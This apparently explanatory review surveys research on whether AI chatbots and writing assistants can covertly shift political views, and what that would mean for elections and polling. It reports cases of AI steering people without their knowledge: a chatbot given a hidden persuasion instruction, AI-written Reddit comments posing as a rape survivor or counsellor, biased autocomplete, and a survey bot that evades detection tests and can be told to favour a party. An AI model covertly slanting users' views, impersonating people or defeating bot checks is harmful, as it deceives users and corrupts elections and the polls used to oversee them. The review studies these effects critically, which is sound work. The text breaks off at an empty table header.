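Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot app with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could bring over their preferences from the AI they already used. They spent four weeks getting used to the app before the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

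- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money or automation. It is also a policy that an AI company might want to promote. They gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to wait for a natural opening and add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and to leave the subject alone if no opening came. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. They knew they were in a study and might encounter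 persuasive information, but the chatbot did not disclose its aim.

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to the app's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

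The researchers measured views with three questions about basic income. They also treated one of the questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal.

| | Shift in views (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Shift on the $1,500 proposal (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 | −0.00 to 0.07 | 1 | −1.6 to 3.7 |
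| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 | 21 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The unmodified chatbot is the baseline for both rows. As a check, the researchers compared the two groups that had used it, before either had the final conversation. The difference was −0.009 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.055 to 0.037.

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant because they had planned a one-sided test, which checks only whether views moved in the intended direction. That test is reasonable for a chatbot with an assigned side, but the ordinary two-sided interval touches zero. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks, each with a single question on basic income, showed no detectable effect.

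The comparison in the table somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while participants in the covert group might have last seen basic income mentioned weeks before they were surveyed. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the British experiment, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, still four times the covert effect. The researchers had planned a second survey to measure persistence, but dropped it because the covert effect they first measured was so small.

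### Why the laboratory effect shrank

Velez and colleagues explain the gap by separating persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A survey experiment guarantees the first step by putting every participant in a conversation about the chosen topic.

In their data, the hidden instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected nobody else, its effect on those who did receive one was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The rarity of openings to make an argument therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between the hidden instruction and the open conversation, and the remaining factor of five has another cause.

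The covert effect was probably limited partly because the arguments were so short. The sentences that named basic income had a median total of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open conversation. The chatbot also argued against basic income less often and less directly than it argued for it, frequently conceding the policy's benefits first. The covert effect was 0.022 standard deviations among supporters, who heard the arguments against, and 0.057 among opponents. Supporters were not harder to persuade, since the open conversation moved them more than it moved opponents. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it fits the idea that the covert effect was limited because the chatbot argued weakly.

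Some of the effect had probably also faded by the time of the survey. Among people whose conversations had given the covert chatbot an opening to raise the topic in the previous 24 hours, its effect was about 0.10 standard deviations. These people were in this group because of the topics they chose to discuss, so they may differ from the rest.

The effect of more exposure is less clear. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 in the lowest third, and their views moved no further. But the interval for this comparison includes a difference larger than the average effect, so the result doesn't rule out that a chatbot with many more openings would persuade more people.

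A pilot experiment on the same app suggests that secrecy did not make the arguments weak. Before the main study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to present its mental health benefits and not to volunteer any harms. The other half got a balanced account. The slanted version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations (interval 0.10 to 0.24), about five times the covert effect on basic income. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks, and by nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer significant.

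The chatbot hid its purpose in both experiments, although Velez and colleagues treat the pilot as close to an open test because they had told people what to discuss. Social media was the subject of the conversation only in the pilot, so the chatbot could argue at length there. The pilot therefore resembles a voter asking a slanted chatbot about a candidate more closely than the main experiment does.

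Few people have such conversations without being paid. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Hackenburg and colleagues had already warned that people might not sustain long political discussions with an AI outside a survey. As Vargiu and Nai point out, people also encounter opposing messages in ordinary life, and they can ignore any of them.

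### What participants noticed

The covert group became slightly more suspicious. Its members rated the chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 higher for bias, each about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. The open conversation raised the same ratings by 1.55 and 1.28 standard deviations.

People in the covert group were also a little less willing to recommend the app or keep using it. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that a company using covert persuasion would lose customers. They may be right, but the evidence is only what people said they would do. During the eight weeks, the covert group sent about as many messages as the other groups and trusted the app as much.

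Still, suspicion rose almost four times as much as opinions moved. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to mention its cause more often or argue for it more forcefully, and users would probably notice.

### What the result rules out

The experiment rules out an average shift of more than about 0.07 standard deviations, or 3.7 percentage points on the $1,500 proposal, for this instruction and this issue, but a shift of one or two points is still possible.

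Other topics could give different results. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections, where people hold firmer views. That fits the small effects of open persuasion in the 2024 presidential race. But many ballots contain questions voters have hardly thought about. When Lin and colleagues' chatbots openly discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, views moved by 10 points or more.

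The experiment also provides little evidence about vote choice. Nobody voted on basic income, and the researchers produced the figure for the $1,500 proposal by converting survey answers into hypothetical votes.

We also can't infer much from an average over all users about the few who ask a chatbot how to vote. They raise the subject themselves, as participants did in the pilot, and some may be undecided and so easier to persuade. But Velez and colleagues suspect that people who bring up politics are mostly politically engaged and hard to persuade. The experiment did not test which tendency is stronger.

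Finally, the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a company could also train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose a small Llama model's replies. This raised the Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. A company could also slant its chatbot's answers on many political subjects at once, though that would give auditors more chances to detect the slant.

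### Suggestions while people write

A writing assistant that suggests the next few words can influence users' views on the subject they are writing about. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one answer. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and those they reported in a survey afterwards.

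*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* also found that biased assistants changed people's views, in two experiments with 2,582 participants. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias, and warning people about it did not remove the effect.

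*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for how people adopt a machine's opinion without noticing, based on how they worked with an opinionated assistant. They accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant controlled which ideas they considered. For example, a writer might see two good reasons for the death penalty and two against it. If the assistant suggests only the reasons against, the essay can end up one-sided even though the writer accepted no claim they think is false. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, so this remains a hypothesis about why attitudes changed in the other experiments.

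In these experiments, researchers set the topic and asked for opinions soon afterwards. The covert chatbot's results are a reason to expect smaller effects in daily life, where people mostly write about other things.

### Undisclosed comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. From late 2024 to early 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They presented the accounts as ordinary users, some with invented experiences relevant to the discussion, such as being a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after a public outcry the researchers decided not to publish the study.

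People on this forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to a draft of the results that had already circulated, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did.

The experiment took place on a real platform, among users who weren't paid to read the comments. But the forum attracts people who want to hear opposing arguments, and users award deltas publicly, which may exaggerate how much their views have changed. The comparison with humans is also loose, because human users choose which posts to answer and many put in little effort. The results are decent evidence that undisclosed AI can persuade people who have invited opposing arguments, but they don't show how the same comments would affect someone scrolling past them in an ordinary feed.

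### Feeds that rank politics

Social media feeds already contain political posts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that about half the posts at the top of American users' feeds on X were political. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 users to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and paid them to use it for seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

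Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty did not change.

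The algorithm leaned modestly towards conservative posts, which made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed. Participants knew which feed they were using, but someone scrolling through X would struggle to notice a difference of this size. The study doesn't show that anyone at the company planned this lean. Earlier research found that the platform's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners.

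People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had influenced whom people followed. Users who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and posts from such accounts would stay in their feeds after they switched it off.

This could also explain why an earlier study, run by academics working with Meta during the 2020 American election, found that giving Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed had no effect on their political attitudes. Like the second half of the X experiment, that study could measure only the effect of turning off an algorithm that might already have influenced people. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because the X users who had originally chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest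 in ways the researchers could not measure.

Following particular social media creators can have similar effects. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid young Americans to follow five progressive video creators for five months around the 2024 election. The participants' policy views moved about 0.1 standard deviations to the left, relative to those of people who followed non-political creators. Creators who rarely discussed politics had roughly the same effect as those who discussed it constantly.

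That is some evidence against the idea that occasional political remarks are too weak to matter. However, these creators devoted whole videos to a political subject, while the chatbot added a sentence or two. Viewers also came to trust the creators. In the covert chatbot experiment, people who trusted the app shifted their views more than those who did not (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

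### From views to actions

All the chatbot effects described so far are on people's stated opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could also get people to act. Models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

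The methods that changed views most were not the best at producing signatures. Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue was among the most effective ways to increase support for the petition but the least effective way to get people to sign it, increasing signing by 16.2 points. Instructing it to combine all the strategies increased signing by 23.7 points. Views changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

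The researchers conclude that effects on attitudes and on behaviour are unrelated, and report correlations of 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions and 0.18 across eight strategies. These estimates are very imprecise because they rest on so few data points. The 95% interval for the second runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. The evidence that different instructions work best for changing attitudes and for changing behaviour is more convincing.

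A survey of opinions could therefore miss some kinds of covert influence. A chatbot that quietly encouraged one party's existing supporters to act might have a political effect without changing their opinions. The basic income chatbot, by contrast, always argued against the user's view, except with neutral users. Nobody has shown that encouraging supporters this way would work covertly, though, and signing a petition takes much less effort than voting. The progressive creators changed their followers' views without any detectable effect on turnout.

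### Does it matter if people know?

In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK judged descriptions of political outreach by either a human or a chatbot. In both countries, they rated outreach by a chatbot as less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to form opinions, and they thought worse of the organisation using it. They also rated outreach that openly aimed to persuade worse than outreach that offered information.

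The participants were judging the prospect of a conversation without having had one. Once a conversation starts, knowing that the other party is an AI seems to offer little protection. Participants in both large 2025 studies knew they were talking to an AI and changed their views anyway. Waldron also describes an experiment in which a chatbot's arguments weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought the chatbot was a human expert, which suggests that the arguments mattered more than who seemed to make them.

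Campaigns therefore have a reason to hide their use of AI even if hiding it doesn't make their messages more persuasive, because disclosure could damage their reputation. Voters may benefit more from knowing that a chatbot is slanted than from knowing it is a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison in which models were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased. But the warnings about biased writing assistants did not reduce the assistants' influence, perhaps because people find it easier to discount an opponent's argument than a sentence they chose to accept as their own.

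## Could such effects decide an election, and would they show in votes or polls?

How much a slanted chatbot could affect an election depends on how many voters ask it about politics and how many of them it persuades. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) describes a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% said they were using them for information about the 2026 midterms.

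Most of the U.S. adults who used AI chatbots for election information wanted facts about the candidates or a way to check something they had heard. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 40% of these users, or about 3% of all U.S. adults, sought suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for.

Nagler estimates that 5% to 18% of chatbot queries are political, but we can't infer from this how many people ask about politics. If 100 people use a chatbot equally often and 10% of their queries are political, ten of them might ask only about politics, or all 100 might ask about it one time in ten. A slanted chatbot would give political answers to ten people in the first case and to all 100 in the second.

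The share of conversations that count as political also depends on the definition of "political". Zu (2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, even counting practical tasks such as drafting a complaint to a government agency. The conversations came from public collections and are not a random sample of users. In both Zu's data and Nagler's, people asked for information much more often than they asked for or expressed opinions.

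Other surveys suggest a larger audience. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of registered voters in a May poll planned to seek political information from chatbots, though people don't always do what they plan. Many more people see AI-written answers in search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults see such summaries at least sometimes. That figure covers searches on any subject, so the share who saw one about the election must be lower.

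### From users to votes

In a hypothetical election with a million voters, 8% use a chatbot for election information. The chatbot favours candidate A, and a net 2 in every 100 of these users switch from candidate B to A, which is 1,600 votes (1,000,000 × 0.08 × 0.02). A's share rises by 0.16 percentage points and B's falls by the same amount, so the margin moves by 0.32 points. If the chatbot instead brought 1,600 extra supporters of A to the polls, the margin would move by only about half as much.

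Two in 100 is consistent with the covert chatbot experiment on basic income, which estimated a shift of one point and could not rule out a shift as large as 3.7 points. It is probably too high for a prominent race, where views are firmer.

A shift of 0.32 points would rarely change the winner of an election. *Effect of influence in voter models and its application* (Paul, Roy and Deb, 2022) lists the 2016 American presidential results, counting only votes for the two main candidates. Trump led Clinton by 0.24 points in Michigan, 0.76 in Pennsylvania and 0.82 in Wisconsin. A shift of 0.32 points towards Clinton would have won her Michigan but not the other two states, and she would still have lost the presidency.

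The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Who is influenced | Share of voters | Net switchers per 100 | Gain in vote share (points) | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask for help choosing a candidate | 3.2% | 2 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| The same people, more easily persuaded | 3.2% | 10 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Everyone who asks about the election | 8% | 2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Everyone who planned to ask in May | 15% | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
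| Everyone who sees AI search summaries | 77% | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| The same people, more easily persuaded | 77% | 2 | 1.54 | 3.08 |

The effect in the last row would decide many elections, but it depends on a glance at a search summary being as persuasive as asking a chatbot for advice, which seems unlikely. The table also includes adults who don't vote. Pew found that 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults, who are more likely to vote. The share of voters who did so is therefore probably a little below 8%.

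Every row assumes that the slant points in one direction. If half the users had a chatbot that favoured A and half had one that favoured B equally strongly, thousands of people might switch without changing the result.

### How many people a study would need

Researchers could randomly give some users a slanted chatbot and others a neutral one, then compare their votes. In a close race, each group needs about 3.92 ÷ *d*² people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* in vote share at the usual 5% significance level. If *d* is 2 points, or 0.02, each group needs about 9,800 people.

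That works only if everyone in the study uses the chatbot for election information. If researchers could only assign access among voters in general, 92% of each group would never ask about the election, and the expected difference would fall to 0.16 points. Because that effect is 12.5 times smaller, each group would need to be about 156 times larger (12.5²), or about 1.5 million people.

Ordinary polls are far too small to detect such effects. Even Pew's survey, which was larger than most, had a margin of error of 1.5 points in either direction.

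### What the Fox News studies had and AI lacks

When an experiment is impossible, researchers look for a natural experiment, an event that exposes some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their politics. For example, between 1996 and 2000, cable companies added Fox News, a conservative television channel, in some American towns and not in others. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, compared how the vote changed in the two groups of towns and found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where the channel was available.

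To compare this with other kinds of persuasion, the two economists calculated a persuasion rate, the share of people who changed their vote among those who were exposed and would otherwise have voted differently. Leaving aside changes in turnout, it is:

persuasion rate = gain in vote share ÷ (extra share of people exposed × share not already voting that way)

Suppose a town's Republican vote rises by 0.5 points after Fox arrives, 10% of its voters watch, and half of those viewers would have voted Republican anyway. The persuasion rate is 0.005 ÷ (0.10 × 0.5), or 10%. If counting occasional viewers raises the audience to 30%, the same 0.5-point rise gives a rate of only 3.3%.

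This is why published figures for Fox News differ so much. The working paper estimated that the channel convinced 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan quotes a later abstract that gives 3% to 28%, depending on how the audience is measured. DellaVigna and Kaplan's chapter *The Political Impact of Media Bias* gives a baseline estimate of 4% to 8%.

If half of the chatbot's users already supported candidate A, moving 2 in every 100 users amounts to a persuasion rate of 4% by the same formula. That is near the bottom of the Fox News range, so assuming the chatbot has this effect isn't absurd. But Fox viewers could watch political programmes for hours every day, while many chatbot users may ask a few questions and leave.

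Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) checked the result with a different natural experiment, using the channel's number in each cable system's line-up, which affects how much people watch it. They found an effect of about the same size in 2000 and a larger one by 2008, as the audience grew and the channel became more conservative. An effect measured once may therefore be a poor guide to the same medium's effect eight years later.

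Both studies could draw on many local cable systems. If unrelated causes make the change in a party's vote vary between towns with a standard deviation of 3 points, researchers need about 565 towns in each group to detect an effect of 0.5 points, and about 5,500 in each to detect one of 0.16 points. Researchers studying AI seldom have so many separate places to compare, though some events might help.

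A new chatbot usually becomes available to a whole country at once, which leaves no towns without it to serve as a comparison group. Features inside other products can arrive more gradually. Bode and Groome report that the language of a question affected whether Google offered an AI overview of election information. But people who search in Spanish differ politically from people who search in English, so they make a poor comparison group. The best comparison group would be users from whom a company had randomly withheld a feature.

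When one chatbot has an outage, researchers can compare its users with users of its rivals. However, an outage doesn't undo what people read the day before, and many users will open another chatbot. The effect would also be tiny. If 8% of voters each consult a chatbot once in the last six weeks of a campaign, at random times, a six-hour outage affects about one voter in 2,100. If the chatbot would have changed the votes of 2% of those people, the outage changes the vote share by about 0.001 points. An outage on election day could matter more for turnout, if people were using the chatbot to look up their polling places.

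Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023. Researchers can study a national ban like this by comparing the country with its neighbours, but people can evade the ban with a VPN, and one country is a very small sample. National votes also change for many other reasons, and if these typically move a party's share by 3 points, they will hide an effect of 0.16 points.

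When a provider replaces a model or alters its instructions on a known date, users of other chatbots can serve as a comparison group. For example, the start time of the instruction that made Grok talk about South Africa is known to within minutes. But a change that lasts a day gives people little time to change their views, and a permanent one may affect them so gradually that there is no visible jump.

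Zu compared chatbot conversations from immediately before and after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner on 6 November 2024. Users in the United States became more likely to take a stance, and their language became more emotional and ideologically extreme. Conversations elsewhere did not change in the same way, so a worldwide software update is an unlikely explanation. A researcher could make the same comparison around the date of a model change. But most political messages contain no opinion, and a change in what users type does not show that their votes changed.

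### Why a recount would find nothing

Election forensics is the search for fraud in official results using statistical patterns that honest voting would be unlikely to produce, such as too many round percentages or very high turnout wherever one party does well.

Osmanov, Ghaghanidze and colleagues (2024) used this approach on Georgia's 2024 parliamentary election. Four precincts recorded more voters than the register listed, and the governing party, Georgian Dream, won over 80% in each. The researchers also simulated elections in which the party won about its official 54%. Compared with the simulations, the real results had fewer precincts where the party got around 60% and more where it got a higher share. From this difference, they estimated that about 175,000 votes had been manipulated.

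The recorded turnout above 100% needs an explanation regardless of the simulation. The figure of 175,000 is less certain because it depends on the assumption that precincts in the same district should vote alike. Osmanov and colleagues argue that the authorities assign voters to precincts essentially at random, often by street. But neighbours tend to resemble each other, and two villages in one district can have very different politics. The mismatch was in rural areas, where such differences could matter most.

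Even a perfect forensic test would miss persuasion, because a voter who changes her mind after talking to a chatbot casts a genuine ballot that officials count correctly. In a precinct with 1,000 voters, a shift of 0.16 percentage points is fewer than two votes, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 16 votes. Persuasion concentrated in one town might produce an odd result there, but a popular local candidate might produce one too.

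Paul and colleagues propose a test for interference large enough to change the winner. They mean miscounts, rigging and similar irregularities, though they also call them "influence". In their model, each voter independently supports the first candidate with probability *p*. Interference then switches a share *s* of that candidate's supporters, which leaves *p* × (1 − *s*). An exit poll estimates *p*, and the official count measures the support left after switching. The test signals interference if the two figures imply that the majority probably changed.

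For the 2016 presidential election, the test flagged Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin but not North Carolina. The poll and the result disagreed by almost the same amount in three of these states:

| State | Clinton in the polls | Clinton in the count | Difference (points) | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 51.88% | 49.88% | −2.00 | Yes |
| Pennsylvania | 51.60% | 49.62% | −1.98 | Yes |
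| North Carolina | 50.11% | 48.09% | −2.02 | No |
| Wisconsin | 52.77% | 49.59% | −3.18 | Yes |
| Nevada | 49.60% | 51.29% | +1.69 | Yes |

North Carolina was an exception only because the polls had Clinton so close to 50% that she might have been behind all along. A simpler explanation for the whole table is that the polls overstated her support by two or three points in four states and understated it in Nevada.

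The test rules this explanation out by assumption, because it treats the polls as a random sample of voters. Paul and colleagues pooled many polls from various times, so some were probably ordinary pre-election polls. With 214,280 people in the Michigan sample, the standard error is only about 0.1 points, which makes a two-point gap look conclusive, but a larger sample reduces only random error. If the Michigan polls overstated Clinton's support by 1.8 points, that would be enough to explain the result. Without that error, they would have put her at about 50.1%, as the polls did in North Carolina, and the test would not have flagged Michigan.

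Paul and colleagues report that the recounts in Wisconsin and Nevada changed little, and that a state audit in Michigan attributed unbalanced records to mistakes by precinct workers. These results suggest that their test was measuring polling error. They think the recounts in these states support their findings, but a request for a recount is evidence only that somebody was suspicious.

They also have a version that needs no poll, but it has to assume how much interference is likely. One distribution they use for this averages about 3.3% of votes. With that average, their formula gives a candidate who loses with 49.5% about 51.3% before any interference, so a narrow defeat is enough to suggest interference.

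None of this would help find a persuasive chatbot, even if the assumptions were true, because people persuaded before they vote give the same answer in an exit poll as on the ballot. The poll and the count would therefore agree.

### Can small biases add up?

A writing tool that slightly changes millions of posts might affect people who never use it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) began by testing whether language models make such changes. They gave nine models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to draft or improve posts while preserving the original meaning. All the models shifted the text in particular directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. A model's stated opinion on a topic only partly predicted how it edited posts. On atheism, the models expressed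 a positive view but made users' posts more negative.

They then put these biases into a mathematical model of a social network. At each step, a person's opinion is a weighted average:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts of people they follow

Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and λ measures stubbornness. The AI changes posts before readers see them. In the simplest version, it moves every post a fixed fraction of the way towards the AI's own neutral point.

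If a population's average opinion is 0.5 and an AI moves each post 5% of the way towards 0.8, one round of edits shifts the average post by 0.015. Readers' opinions then move slightly, they write slightly different posts, and the AI edits those too. Whether the network amplifies or dampens the bias depends on λ, which measures how stubborn people are. If λ is 0.3, the average opinion eventually settles 0.031 higher, about twice the effect of one round. If λ is 0.1, it settles 0.093 higher, about six times the effect. If λ is 0.6, it settles only 0.010 higher, less than the effect of one round.

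In the researchers' simulations, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This number combines measurements with assumptions:

| Part of the simulation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| How the AI changes posts | Measured from a language model's edits |
| Who follows whom | Real data on about 80,000 Twitter users |
| People's original opinions | Drawn at random |
| How stubborn people are | Assumed, and varied |
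| How many let AI edit all their posts | Assumed to be 60% |
| The change in average opinion | Calculated by the model |

There is good evidence that the models slant what people write, but nobody measured whether this changed anyone's opinion. The ratio of 8.9 is the largest across several settings, and the assumption that 60% of users let AI edit every post is extreme. LinkedIn discontinued its tool for improving posts shortly after the researchers submitted their paper. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform.

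The researchers did test one feature that X had deployed, a button that asks Grok to explain a post. Using X's published instructions, they had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's statements supported the stance of pro-life posts more often than that of pro-choice posts, by about 24 percentage points (interval 9 to 38). The difference was no longer statistically significant when they removed an instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". This is evidence that one line of instructions can slant what readers see, although all the posts were about abortion and dated from 2016.

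Social influence would also bias an ordinary study that compares a chatbot's users with non-users. If the chatbot moved its users by 2 points and they in turn moved everyone else by 0.5, the study would find a difference of 1.5 points. If 8% of voters used the chatbot, multiplying that difference by their share would give an estimated effect of 0.12 points on the election, when the true effect would be 0.62 (0.08 × 2 + 0.92 × 0.5). The more users pass on what they learned, the more such a study underestimates the total effect.

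### The case for minimal effects

Many political scientists doubt that campaigns and media change many votes in general elections, a position known as "minimal effects". Most voters have a settled party, and the two sides' messages partly cancel out. The evidence so far on chatbots fits this view fairly well. Few people consult them about elections, most of those who do are looking for facts, and the covert experiment on basic income found very little persuasion.

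Reaching voters is also expensive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations based on real-world figures to estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Most people have no reason to start a conversation with a campaign's chatbot. The paper concludes that persuasion by chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy, but that it could if getting people to talk to them became easier.

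These costs would still be low for anyone who knew in advance which state would be close. Reversing the 2016 result in Michigan would have required about 5,500 people to switch their votes, which would cost roughly $260,000 to $400,000 at the paper's prices. The actual cost would probably be higher, because this estimate assumes a constant price per voter, and the most persuadable people are the cheapest to win over.

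The cost argument applies mainly to outsiders, because AI providers don't have to attract an audience. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, and providers could slant the answers these users get at almost no extra cost. Opposing campaigns ordinarily cancel out some of each other's effects, but hidden slants may escape this because a party can't easily answer private conversations it hasn't seen.

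Fox News, an openly slanted source, changed votes over several years, which is evidence against the strongest version of minimal effects. But its effect was less than one percentage point in the towns that had it. For chatbots, the most reasonable expectation is an effect well below that in most elections, which would matter only in very close ones. That expectation depends on today's usage and could quickly become outdated if AI summaries turned out to persuade even a small share of the people who see them.

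### When the respondents are machines

Polls might reveal a shift in opinion before an election, but AI can also answer polls. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes online surveys as an invented person. It gives each invented person an age, income, education and home state, remembers its earlier answers, and types with plausible mistakes. It made ten errors in 6,000 attempts at questions researchers use to catch careless respondents and bots. It usually declined when a survey asked for something few people can do, such as quoting the Constitution exactly.

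Westwood then added a sentence telling the program to favour one party. Its personas reported the same party loyalties as before, but the share who preferred the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38% to 97% when the instruction favoured Republicans, and fell to 1% when it favoured Democrats.

It takes very few of these respondents to make a poll show the wrong leader. If 1,600 people answer and one candidate is ahead by one percentage point, the lead is 16 people, and 17 fake supporters of the rival would reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. The calculation was hypothetical, and he did not find that anyone had manipulated those polls.

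In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI respondents on seven commercial survey platforms. They used five tests, including typing rhythm and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would notice. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a platform that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among people who took the survey in person. Some who failed online may have been humans who pasted in text or looked up answers.

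One AI agent, whose designer knew the tests, passed every test it faced. Zhang and colleagues consider such agents an unlikely problem because this one cost $6.23 per survey to run and earned $1. That loss gives people who fill in surveys for money little reason to use one, but a political operator doesn't need to make a profit. At that price, 52 responses would cost about $324, though the operator would still need accounts on the platform and would have to get them selected for the right poll.

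Fake respondents can distort experiments as well as polls. If a tenth of the participants are bots unaffected by the message, a true effect of 2 points will look like 1.8. Bots can also exaggerate effects. Westwood's program correctly identified the purpose of two well-known political science experiments in 85% and 96% of attempts, and he warns that such programs can give the answers a researcher hopes to find. Persuasion studies that recruit people online therefore warrant caution.

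*Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI can make it harder to tell measuring public opinion from manufacturing it. A false poll could influence voters or donors even if no chatbot had changed anyone's mind beforehand.

Westwood thinks polls that recruit people at randomly chosen addresses are probably safe from this, because nobody can volunteer for them. But they are expensive, and Dimock (2026) notes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that cheaper polls open to volunteers have become more common. Fake respondents in these volunteer polls especially distort estimates for young people, who are also among the most likely to ask chatbots about elections.

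Pew avoided the problem by recruiting its survey panel randomly, but only 427 of the respondents used chatbots for election information. To detect a 2-point effect, researchers would need about 19,600 such users, split into two equal groups. Because these users make up 8% of adults, researchers would have to survey about 245,000 people to find that many.

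## Which methods carry over to AI, and what records would they need?

A large provider could probably use its own records to find people who ask its chatbot about an election. Outside researchers can find them only through enormous surveys. Access to these records would solve some of the problems in studying AI influence, but each of the older methods depends on an assumption, and some of these assumptions are false for AI however much data researchers get.

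| Method | Assumption | Operator using AI | Slanted chatbot or feed | Model with its own aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
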